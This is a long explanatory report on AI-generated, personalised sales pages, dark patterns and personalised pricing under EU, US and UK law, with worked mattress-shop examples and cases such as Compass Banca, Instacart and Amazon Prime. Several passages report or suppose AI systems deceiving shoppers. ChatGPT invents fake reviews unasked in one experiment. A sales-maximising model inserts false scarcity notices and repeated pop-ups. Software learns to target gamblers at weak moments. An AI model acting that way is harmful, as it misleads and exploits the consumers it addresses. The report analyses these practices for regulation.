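Relevance means fitting a page to a person's need. When Marta searches for "mattress for bad back", showing her reviews from buyers with bad backs saves her some reading. *Preserving Consumer Autonomy through European Union Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Fassiaux, 2023) argues that this kind of personalisation can increase people's autonomy, meaning their ability to decide without undue commercial influence, if they can see how it works and adjust it. Persuasion gives people reasons or attractions they can weigh up, so praise for a mattress's foam is still persuasion when software has chosen which praise to show.

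Manipulation overlaps with deceptive personalisation but doesn't require personal data. *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis* (Leiser and Santos, 2024) defines manipulation as influence that subverts someone's capacity to make a conscious decision. A fake countdown can do this to every visitor alike. Discrimination means treating people worse because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. It can happen without deception, as when a lender openly charges women more. Personalised pricing changes what people pay, and only some of it counts as deceptive personalisation.

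A shop can use the same piece of data to make a page more relevant to a customer or to exploit her. Marta was on her phone at 11.40 p.m. The shop could use the hour to switch to a darker screen or, because tired people decide hastily, to show her an offer that expires at midnight. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Commission is concerned about personalised adverts that use sensitive data, such as health data, or information about a person's emotional or financial distress. But a ban on such data could also remove the reviews about back pain that Marta wants, so it matters how the shop uses the data.

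### Four test cases

Suppose a shop has two kettles left, with no more on the way, and shows "only 2 left" only to visitors who tend to panic. NUS Law's *Enforcing Unfair Competition Law Against AI-Driven Dark Patterns* describes how software could aim scarcity messages at the people most susceptible to urgency. The shop's message misleads nobody, and a panicky visitor would see the same page if the shop showed the notice to everyone, which would be acceptable. The difference is why the shop chose her. A calm visitor who plans to come back next week needs the stock figure more than she does, so the shop is choosing visitors for their tendency to panic rather than their need for the information. The definition therefore covers this case, but it is a mild one, and the shop can fix it by showing everyone the notice.

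A stronger case is a page that uses facts to maintain a false belief. A search history or a chat with a shopping assistant could now identify the few people who, in the FTC's example, think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A bakery could tell them that its recipe comes from Copenhagen and its butter from Jutland, without mentioning that its factory is in Ohio. Sellers don't usually have to correct every mistake their customers make, but this bakery is being deceptive because it chose its facts to maintain the mistake. A court's confidence would depend on the evidence about the belief, and a search for "pastries imported from Denmark" is better evidence than a vague statistical prediction.

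Two truthful pages can also stress qualities that seem incompatible. The mattress shop might tell people with bad backs that its medium-firm mattress is "firmer than our Classic", and tell side sleepers that it is "softer than our Sport". Neither customer sees the other's page, and one product can suit different people for different reasons. A page is deceptive if it gives its reader a false impression of the mattress. If a side sleeper's page leads her to expect a soft mattress and she receives a medium-firm one, the page misled her, whether or not the shop had other pages. It isn't deceptive in itself for two pages to seem to conflict, but it is a good reason to check both.

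The clearest exploitation is a cancellation process that grows longer for customers who are likely to give up. NUS Law suggests that AI could help design the menus that a particular user would find hardest to navigate. Suppose impatient customers have a 20% chance of giving up at each screen, and patient customers a 2% chance. With one screen, 80% of impatient customers and 98% of patient ones manage to cancel. With five, 33% (0.8⁵) and 90% (0.98⁵) do. A service that shows five screens only to impatient customers therefore keeps two-thirds of the impatient customers who try to leave. They had already decided to cancel, and the extra screens give them nothing. A single screen offering a discount that is as easy to refuse as to accept would be ordinary persuasion.

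### Weak moments and persuasion profiles

The UCPD treats vulnerability as an exception that applies to certain groups. In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) argue that vulnerability online is "a universal state of defencelessness and susceptibility" to imbalances of power. They call this digital vulnerability.

Helberger and colleagues recognise that some people are easier to exploit than others. They distinguish potential vulnerability from actual vulnerability, and inherent sources, such as the need for health and companionship, from situational ones. Someone who has had an upsetting experience at work may be easy to pressure for a few days. A company that holds enough data to recognise those days has made that person potentially vulnerable, even if it never uses the data. Helberger and colleagues also attribute much of consumers' vulnerability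 to the design of the marketplace. Its software can collect data continuously, change a page at any moment and show each customer a different version, so it can keep searching for whatever persuades each of them.

An ordinary nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, steers everyone in the same way without removing any options, while a "hypernudge" adapts to the individual. Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns*, a book chapter by Harry Brignull, describes systems that learn which techniques work on someone and then choose dark patterns to match. For instance, a system that detected dyslexia could use more trick wording, and one that detected difficulty with numbers could offer confusing bundles.

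Such a system might store what it learns in a persuasion profile, which estimates how one person responds to different techniques. Brignull reproduces an example from research by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues. On a scale from −1 to 1, the person scores about 0.7 for evidence that a product is popular, 0.6 for scarcity, 0 for appeals to earlier commitments and −0.4 for authority. "Only 2 left" should therefore encourage this customer, while an expert's endorsement should put them off. The estimates are rough, and the one for authority could lie anywhere between −0.95 and −0.3.

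Kaptein's team also tested whether matching messages to people's profiles changes their behaviour. Hundreds of people who were trying to snack less filled in a questionnaire about persuasion and then received text messages. Those whose messages matched their profiles cut down more than any other group. This is weaker evidence about shops, because the participants shared the messages' aim and had answered questions about themselves. Perla and colleagues' review, described earlier, found that targeting by guessed personality had almost no effect on behaviour. But a system that tries different messages on a customer and records the results can tailor its messages without guessing the customer's personality.

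Helberger and colleagues cite some scholars who object that if everyone is vulnerable, the word no longer identifies the people who need the most help. The distinction between potential and actual vulnerability answers part of this objection, since people can share a risk but face very different amounts of it. A court would still need another way to decide how much influence is too much.

### The Compass Banca ruling

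The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related question in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian bank. The bank offered people signing for a personal loan an optional insurance policy that covered risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority argued that customers widely saw the two as a single offer because of framing, a bias in which the way a choice is presented changes how people understand it. In 2019, after the bank had resisted a seven-day gap between the two contracts, the authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. On appeal, an Italian court asked whether the average consumer should be defined more realistically, as someone whose rationality has limits.

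*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) explains that in November 2024 the Court kept the average consumer as the benchmark but accepted that cognitive biases can impair that person's decisions. A "reasonably" observant person can still make predictable mistakes. However, the risk of a bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. An authority or court must establish that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances.

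The case summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025) adds that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always an aggressive practice. But an authority that has found a practice unfair may require a cooling-off period, unless a measure less restrictive for the business would work equally well.

Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently. The Court didn't discuss whether everyone is vulnerable online. But the threshold could be easier to meet for a website than for a bank branch, because a trader that tests its pages records how much each version changes behaviour. If the trader's test shows that four extra screens stop most impatient customers from cancelling, an authority that obtains the results has strong evidence of distortion.

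### The average consumer or the actual visitor

When a trader targets a group, the law already considers the average member of that group. A generated page may target one person, and the system that made it may have predicted how that person would react. A court should therefore arguably ask whether the page was likely to mislead or pressure that person, rather than a hypothetical shopper.

The choice of standard can decide a case. Suppose one visitor in twenty panics at scarcity notices, which double that person's chance of buying from 4% to 8% and leave everyone else's at 4%. If the shop shows everyone the notice, its overall rate rises only to 4.2%, and the typical visitor behaves as before. If the shop shows it only to those who panic, the notice doubles sales among the people who see it.

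Each step of the argument has problems. The law's existing adjustment for vulnerable people is narrower than it sounds. Helberger and colleagues say that the UCPD's provision on vulnerable groups plays an extremely limited role in practice. Grief and a fear of missing out don't fit neatly into the provision's list of infirmity, age and credulity, though scholars disagree about whether that list is exhaustive. The law also deliberately uses an imaginary average consumer so that courts can judge different traders by the same standard. If courts used one real customer instead, a trader might be held responsible for a misunderstanding that nobody could have foreseen.

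A personalised page targets everyone whom the selection rule would pick out, so it is also misleading to say that it targets one person. Marta may be the only one who sees that exact page, but the software learnt what to show her from people who resemble her, and it would treat the next similar visitor in much the same way.

The trader may not know what the system has predicted. An advertising platform may hold the data, or a model may combine thousands of signals without labelling anyone as likely to panic. Leiser and Santos describe systems whose outputs vary even for identical inputs and whose reasoning is unclear. Osborne Clarke's *AI-Driven Hyper-Personalisation* (2025) warns that software told to maximise spending could learn on its own to target online gamblers when they repeatedly restart a session or play late at night. A gambling company that gives software this goal and data on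 how people play can reasonably foresee such targeting, but a baker whose website builder uses no data about visitors can't.

Businesses also need to know the rules in advance. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, argued in May that rules based on categories of vulnerability, such as age or health, could create legal uncertainty. It argued that they could also conflict with data minimisation, the principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. For example, a shop that had to protect dyslexic visitors individually would first have to find out which visitors were dyslexic.

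These objections defeat a standard based on whatever is true of the individual visitor, but they are much weaker against one based on the average member of the group that the system selected. The group standard still uses a hypothetical person, and it requires no new data because a shop that doesn't profile its visitors would face only the ordinary test. It would have to cover groups selected using unlabelled signals as well as named traits, or traders could avoid it by choosing systems they don't understand. It would still be difficult to prove whom an opaque model selects and why.

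Reformers disagreed about the standard before the Commission proposed the DFA in November 2026. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends redefining the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, finds no need for a fundamental revision and suggests writing the Court's recent rulings into the new law's preamble. The research project DSA Observatory (2026) would set aside the imaginary consumer and make exploiting digital vulnerability a breach of professional diligence. That option focuses on the trader's conduct, on which the kettle case also depends.

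### Personalised prices

A price can be accurate and still exploit the person who pays it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*, the FTC defines personalised pricing as using personal data to set prices based on what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. Suppose the mattress shop estimates that Marta would pay up to €600 and Tom up to €350.

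| | One price of €400 | Personalised prices |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | Pays €400, €200 below her limit | Pays €550, €50 below her limit |
| Tom | Doesn't buy | Pays €330, €20 below his limit |
| Shop, which pays €300 per mattress | Earns €100 | Earns €280 |

The usual defence is that Tom now gets a mattress. The combined gain to all three also rises, from €300 to €350. But the buyers' share falls from €200 to €70, and most of the shop's extra profit comes from Marta.

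Whether the shop has exploited Marta depends on why she would pay €600. If she is rich, her price resembles the full fare on a train that offers student discounts. She may resent it, but the shop hasn't used a weakness. If her back hurts and she can't face another evening of searching, the shop is charging her more because she is in pain. An estimate of what she will pay may combine wealth and desperation in one number, so the shop might not know which it is using. Data on how likely someone is to compare shops are easier to judge, because a surcharge for people who don't compare has little to do with ability to pay. According to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026), the FTC's concept of personalised pricing includes prices based on this likelihood.

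Personalised prices can also mislead. If Marta assumes that everyone pays €550, the page helps maintain a false belief, as the bakery's does. The FTC used similar reasoning in a policy statement it proposed in August 2026. CBS News' *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law* (2026) reports the agency's argument that people expect the same price as other customers, not one based on their browsing or past purchases. The proposal doesn't treat all personalised pricing as unlawful. Where customers reasonably expect a uniform price, companies should clearly disclose that the price is personalised and on what basis.

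Disclosure would correct Marta's belief and might prompt her to look elsewhere. But it wouldn't help much if she is in too much pain to shop around, which is why the shop could charge her more.

Outsiders know little about how common such pricing is. On 28 October, the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information for a study of it. *FTC probes whether major US companies charge customers different prices* (Sinkewicz, 2026) lists Delta, Uber and Walmart among the nine.

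### The Instacart experiment

The best-documented recent study concerns Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the journalism group More Perfect Union asked volunteers to fill identical baskets at the same time. They ran five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store, with 18 to 20 products per basket. Of the 437 people who submitted prices, 193 provided data complete enough to analyse.

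Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the products it tested had more than one price. Among those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one shop in Washington, D.C. had five different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. At a Seattle shop, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8% of participants got the lowest total.

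The report estimates that differences of this size could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is in effect the gap between always getting the most expensive basket and always getting the cheapest. A household that was given prices at random would lose much less.

The experiment shows that people paid different prices, but not that Instacart personalised them. The researchers compared prices by age, race, sex, income and, in some tests, previous use of Instacart. They found no meaningful differences, though with about 39 people per shop they could have missed small ones. Instacart was running an A/B test on prices. It said it assigned them at random and used no personal data, which fits the results. A/B tests can still lead towards personalisation, because they show a company which products and customers are least sensitive to price.

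One finding comes closer to deception. Every participant at a Washington shop could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the customer. The apparent discount ranged from about 6% to 11%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. If some of those original prices were fictitious, the customers who saw them were misled about their savings, even though they paid no more than anyone else.

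Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended the price tests in December 2025. Instacart had told the researchers that brands advertising on its service may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Discounts can have the same effect as personalised prices while angering customers less. If the mattress shop listed the mattress at €550 for everyone and sent Tom a €220 voucher because he seemed about to leave, he and Marta would pay the same amounts as in the table.

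## European Union rules and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

No single EU law governs AI-generated sales pages. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) covers what traders tell buyers and what they hide from them, the Digital Services Act sets rules for online platforms, and the AI Act restricts some uses of AI. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the UCPD and close some of the gaps between these laws. It is not yet binding.

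### The rules in force

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) applies to AI-generated web pages just as it does to pages written by a copywriter. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the UCPD as a "general safety net". The directive covers conduct before, during and after a sale by any trader who targets consumers in the EU. A shop in Istanbul that generates German-language pages for buyers in Berlin therefore has to comply.

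Since 2022, the UCPD's blacklist has banned traders from posting false customer reviews, and from presenting reviews as coming from real buyers without taking reasonable steps to check that they do. In the shoe-shop experiment, ChatGPT invented reviews without being asked to, and a shop that published those pages in the EU would break the law.

If a trader uses automated decision-making to personalise a price, a related directive on consumer rights requires it to tell the buyer so before the sale. The mattress shop can therefore charge Marta €550 and Tom €330 as long as it discloses that the prices are personalised. It doesn't have to tell Marta what Tom pays.

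Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes other people's material, such as a marketplace or a social network, so the mattress shop's own website does not count. Article 25 also excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. Since the UCPD covers most tricks that push people into buying, Article 25 adds little protection for shoppers. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) points out that EU law does not officially define dark patterns beyond online platforms.

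The AI Act bans a narrow class of manipulation. Article 5 prohibits selling or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be an effect of the system rather than its aim. A parallel ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Because the harm must be significant, they do not cover most shopping. A false stock notice that makes someone buy a decent mattress a week early would probably not cause significant harm, but software that learnt to target gamblers during losing streaks might.

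The labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. A 2026 amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, gave companies until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems already on the market.

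These rules do not require an "AI-generated" label on ordinary sales copy, because the duty to label text visibly covers only text that informs the public about matters of public interest. However, a business must disclose deepfakes, and the definition includes realistic generated images of existing objects. A generated image of a mattress in a sunny bedroom might count if shoppers would take it for a real photograph.

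### What the proposal would add

The proposal, COM(2026) 1100, would re-enact the UCPD as a regulation and add a chapter called "Digital fairness", which contains nearly twenty new obligations by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's count.

Article 10, the broadest of these, would ban traders from designing, organising or running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the mattress shop.

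Article 10 also refers to a new blacklist of ten dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances. According to The Next Web's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), they include false claims of low stock, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the European Digital Rights (EDRi) network, adds fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Two days before publication, Ormiston's *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) also mentioned free trials that turn into paid subscriptions.

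The published proposal has separate rules on subscriptions. A free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted it. Traders would have to send reminders before renewals and let customers cancel online in a few clicks. The cancellation rule would address the earlier example of a service that shows five cancellation screens to impatient customers and one to everybody else. Today, an authority would have to show that the extra screens were a disproportionate barrier and that they affected people's decisions.

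Article 5(4)(c) would remove that kind of argument by making any breach of the new chapter an unfair commercial practice in itself. An authority would still have to interpret the obligation. People can disagree about whether a page "manipulates" its readers, so applying Article 10's general ban would take more argument than applying the blacklist.

Traders might look for designs that have the same effect as a forbidden one. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). This could matter a lot for software that learns from sales. If the software can no longer pre-tick the box for a €30 mattress protector, its training may lead it to add the protector through a large "Complete my order" button and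 offer the order without it through a small grey link, because this sells nearly as many protectors. Hurried buyers would still pay for something they didn't choose. An authority could challenge the button under Article 10 or Article 29, and a court might then have to decide whether training the software on sales was itself conduct that undermined compliance.

### Two mattress pages under both sets of rules

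Suppose the mattress shop asks its model to increase sales, and the model changes both of the shop's pages. Tom's page now shows "only 2 left", although the product record lists 58. Marta is offered the protector on her page and refuses it. The shop then uses a pop-up to ask her three times to reconsider, each time with a true sentence about how protectors keep foam clean. The €40 collection charge still appears only in the last line of her page. The shop has also personalised the prices.

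| What the shop does | Present law | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Tells Tom "only 2 left" when it has 58 | Unlawful if likely to change an average consumer's decision | Unlawful in all circumstances |
| Asks Marta three times to reconsider her refusal | Doubtful | Probably unlawful in all circumstances |
| Mentions the €40 charge only in the last line | Unlawful if the average reader would miss it and decide differently | The same test, and possibly Article 10 |
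| Charges Marta €550 and Tom €330 | Lawful if the shop discloses that the prices are personalised | Unlawful if the shop knows with reasonable certainty that Marta is vulnerable and the pricing is reasonably likely to cause harm |

The result for Tom's page hardly changes, but an authority would have less to prove, since it would only need to compare the notice with the stock figure. According to *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, used almost the same example, a false claim that only five items were left, when she presented the proposal.

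Marta's pop-ups show a gap in the present rules. Every sentence in them is true, so they are not a misleading action. An authority could call them an aggressive practice, but three pop-ups about a €30 protector may not put enough pressure on her to qualify. Article 25 of the DSA doesn't apply because the shop isn't a platform, and €30 is too little to count as significant harm under the AI Act. The new blacklist covers repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, so the authority would mainly have to show that the pop-up appeared repeatedly. A single reminder would presumably remain lawful.

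A court would find the placement of the €40 charge as hard to judge as before, because it would still have to decide what an average reader notices on a phone and whether the charge would have changed that reader's mind.

### Vulnerable buyers, adverts and prices

The UCPD gives special protection to people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Article 5(3) of the proposal would replace infirmity with disability and add any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a person's judgment. This would make it much easier to include grief, which is hard to fit into the present list.

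Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied. She points out that exhaustion, loneliness and money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and complains that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough". The new wording is broader than the old, but its gravity requirement would exclude many moments that a shop can exploit. Marta, tired and sore at 11.40 p.m., may be easy to rush even if a court would not call her state grave.

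The Commission also kept the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers, which some reformers wanted to abandon. Parliament may reconsider this. Ströbele Romero reports that Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democrat member, told a committee that most people can be deceived online and everyone is at risk. Jeannette Baljeu of the liberal Renew group made a similar point.

Article 12 would limit adverts based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. It would ban such adverts where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, and for people of any age where the profiling uses sensitive data such as health, religion or sexual orientation. The DSA already imposes similar limits on online platforms, and Article 12 would extend them to other traders.

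Marta's search for "mattress for bad back" shows how hard this could be to apply. An advertising network that followed her searches for weeks and recorded that she had back pain would be profiling her with health data. An advert based only on the phrase she has just typed is harder to classify, because the phrase hints at her health but software can match an advert to it without keeping or predicting anything about her. If courts treated that matching as profiling too, the shop might have to stop showing Marta adverts for the kind of mattress she was looking for.

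Article 13 would ban personalised prices that rely on profiling and are reasonably likely to cause harm, where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article would oblige traders to process more personal data to establish this, which answers CIPL's objection about having to identify dyslexic visitors. However, a shop could also reduce its legal risk by avoiding finding out whether a buyer is a minor or vulnerable.

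"Reasonable certainty" is an awkward standard for software that predicts probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 customers a 70% chance of being in pain severe enough to impair their judgment, and the shop charges all of them €50 extra. If the predictions are accurate and independent, about 700 of these customers are in that condition. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 14, so the shop can be practically sure that it has overcharged more than 650 vulnerable people. Yet there is a 30% chance that any particular customer is not in that condition. Whether the shop has broken the rule could depend on whether the court considers customers one at a time or as a group. Considering them as a group would better fit how such software selects people.

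According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the proposal contains no such ban. Ströbele Romero reports that a Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a lawful business model. However, the ban would still have allowed most personalised adverts.

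Without that ban, a trader could use browsing data to find adults who seem lonely or short of money and send them offers that expire at midnight. The trader would not breach Article 12 as long as it used no sensitive data. An authority would have to rely on the general tests for unfair practices, or on Article 10 if the pressure continued on the trader's own page.

EDRi also objects that several limits protect only minors. Ströbele Romero summarises Domínguez de Olazábal's argument that practices harmful to everyone should be illegal for everyone, and that rules for minors alone will lead to age checks on more websites. The concern about age checks is weaker against Articles 12 and 13, since neither requires traders to check anyone's age. The Commission has left age checks to a separate proposal, the KIDS Act.

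### Software that shops for people

An AI agent can read a generated page and place an order, so the buyer may not see the page. Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers such agents. In *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, Scannell and Casey (2026) consider this article the most important part of the proposal for businesses that build or use AI. It applies to any trader that offers consumers software able to make contracts for them without human intervention, including a shop's own assistant or an independent agent that compares many shops.

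When people first use an agent, they would have to choose how much freedom to give it, and they could change this setting at any time. They could confirm every purchase, confirm only purchases that meet criteria they set, or let the agent buy without asking. People who let an agent buy on its own would keep all their consumer rights. Article 26 excludes financial services. Article 27 would relax the duty to provide information when software acts for both the buyer and the seller.

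Suppose Tom lets his agent buy any mattress under €350 without asking. If the agent's provider earns a commission from the mattress shop, or has any other conflict of interest with it, Article 26(4)(b) would require the agent to disclose this and get Tom's confirmation, whatever setting he chose. Scannell and Casey point out that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time.

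The rule gives providers a good reason to avoid commissions, but it may help buyers less when their agents still take them. In the book experiment, over half of the readers who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book. Tom's agent could present the mattress just as warmly before asking him to confirm, but he would at least have a chance to compare prices before the agent paid.

### Who could fine whom

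National authorities would continue to handle most cases. For the largest cross-border ones, the Commission could investigate traders itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, places these fines in a separate enforcement reform, but the power depends on both that reform and the DFA. Article 35(6) of the DFA contains the 6% limit, while the reform, a revised regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, would govern the Commission's investigations. The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, which is a major reason it wants the DFA to be a regulation instead of a directive.

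Under the current cooperation rules, a case of this size must involve likely harm to consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. An advertising platform or a large marketplace could easily meet that condition, but a mattress shop that sells in three countries could not.

In smaller cross-border cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable. These amounts would not change. In the earlier example of a false stock notice that was rarely detected, it would have taken a fine of €600,000 to cancel the shop's gain on average. A 4% fine reaches that amount only if the shop has a turnover of at least €15 million in those countries. A smaller shop would probably be deterred more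 by a higher chance of being caught than by the new 6% limit, which is unlikely ever to apply to it.

### Reactions to the proposal

Before the proposal, the digital rights group EDRi (2026) asked for fake scarcity and hidden ways of opting out to be blacklisted. The proposed blacklist partly meets this request by including false low-stock claims. Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the list because it gives companies clear boundaries, but her main complaint is that other parts of the proposal still leave users to protect themselves.

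Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks (a count of consecutive days of use) and some interactions with AI. Traders would have to let adults turn these features off, but could leave them on by default. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the settings to confuse and annoy people, as cookie banners do, until somebody proposes weaker rules. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate on the law for the Greens in Parliament, has also made the comparison with cookie banners.

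According to Ströbele Romero, Virkkunen replied that many adults like these features, for instance when a streak keeps them exercising or learning a language, and that the off switch will have to be very visible. This is a good argument against a ban but a weaker one for leaving the features on by default, because people who like streaks could turn them on. Most people will keep whichever setting is the default.

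Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. These respondents already wanted new rules, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public prefers. Her complaint doesn't apply to the blacklist, which requires no action from users.

Business groups object that much of this is already law. Before the proposal, BVDW (2025), which represents Germany's digital industry, argued that existing legislation regulates dark patterns in principle. After the proposal appeared, three European retail associations asked Parliament and the Council to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps, and to spare businesses that already comply, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

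Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that present law often forbids these designs, but argues that it hasn't stopped them from spreading because regulators have to make a complicated legal assessment each time. The mattress pages partly support both arguments. The bans on false stock claims and pre-ticked add-ons mostly repeat existing law, since EU buyers can already reclaim payments for extras they didn't actively choose. The ban on nagging is new for an ordinary shop. Even a ban that repeats existing law can be useful if it is more precise, because the maker of a website builder can program its software never to tick a box in advance but cannot program it to show "professional diligence".

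Legal scholars disagree about who should be able to update the UCPD's blacklist. Only Parliament and the Council can now add to it. Article 10(3) would let the Commission add or change dark patterns by delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts itself but either institution can block. Sibony and colleagues welcome this but call it too narrow because it covers only digital practices. They want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, including the parts that apply in ordinary shops.

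The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog questions whether the Commission could lawfully add bans to the list. Under the EU's treaties, the Commission can change only the non-essential parts of a law, and a new ban that applies in all circumstances could well be essential. If the EU's courts decided that it was, they could strike down the addition years after traders had redesigned their pages to comply. The wider power that Sibony and colleagues propose would give opponents more to challenge. But without a quick way to update it, the list could soon lag behind software that tries new designs every day.

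The Commission's main figure for the benefits is €13.7 billion a year. Domínguez de Olazábal cites it from the impact assessment as the harm to consumers that the measures could prevent, including the value of the time they lose. That is about €30 per person for a population of roughly 450 million. The total depends on the value given to an hour. If half of it were time, valued at €15 an hour, that half would equal one hour per person per year spent on things like cancelling subscriptions and refusing pop-ups. The forecast covers the whole package, including games and subscriptions, so it can't be used to estimate the harm caused by AI-generated pages.

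Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions when the Commission published the text, and they can change any of it. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for redesigning consumer websites across the EU. If the negotiations took two years, traders would have to comply from about the end of 2029.

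## United States and United Kingdom rules

The United States has no federal law specifically about AI-generated sales pages, so cases depend on older laws that the FTC enforces and on a few state and city rules. The United Kingdom rewrote its general consumer law in 2024 and gave its regulator the power to fine businesses without going to court.

### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC's largest dark-pattern case concerned Prime, Amazon's subscription for fast delivery, films and music. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes a page that interrupted shoppers on their way to the checkout. A prominent orange button offered free two-day delivery and enrolled anyone who clicked it, even if they left without buying anything. To refuse, shoppers had to find a blue link, which in 2018 read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price was in small print at the bottom. On another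 page, Amazon preselected the delivery option that came with a Prime trial.

Customers could join Amazon Prime with one or two clicks. To cancel on a computer, they had to get through four pages, 15 options and at least six clicks. On a phone, it took eight pages. The button marked "End Membership" only opened this process. On the last page, just one of the five buttons ended the membership immediately. Amazon called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic. According to the complaint, Amazon measured its success by the number of cancellations it prevented.

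The FTC relied on Section 5 and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). ROSCA covers online "negative options", in which a seller treats a customer's silence as consent to a charge. It requires the seller to disclose the material terms before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*).

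ROSCA also gives the FTC stronger remedies. The agency usually can't fine a business for a first breach of Section 5 alone, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder to obtain refunds in such cases. A breach of ROSCA can lead to both fines and refunds. Under federal law, a shop that hides a subscription could have to pay a very large sum, while one that falsely displays "only 2 left" beside a mattress might face little more than an order to stop.

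On 17 September 2025, the judge found that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing details before disclosing all the terms, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025). The trial opened the following week, and the parties settled two days later, so no court decided whether the orange button or the Iliad process was unlawful. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither Amazon nor its executives admitted guilt. The case is a weak precedent on these designs, though it shows which ones the FTC is willing to challenge.

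Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people, according to the FTC. Under the order, it must show a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the cost and renewal terms during enrolment, and let people cancel by the method they used to join. It also cannot use a button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". An AI model could write many variations on that sentence, so the requirement for a clear button is more useful than the ban on one wording.

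The refunds average about $43 a person, or roughly three months of Prime at $14.99 a month. According to the complaint, Prime fees bring in $25 billion a year, and the whole settlement equals about a tenth of that. The Iliad process had run for about seven years.

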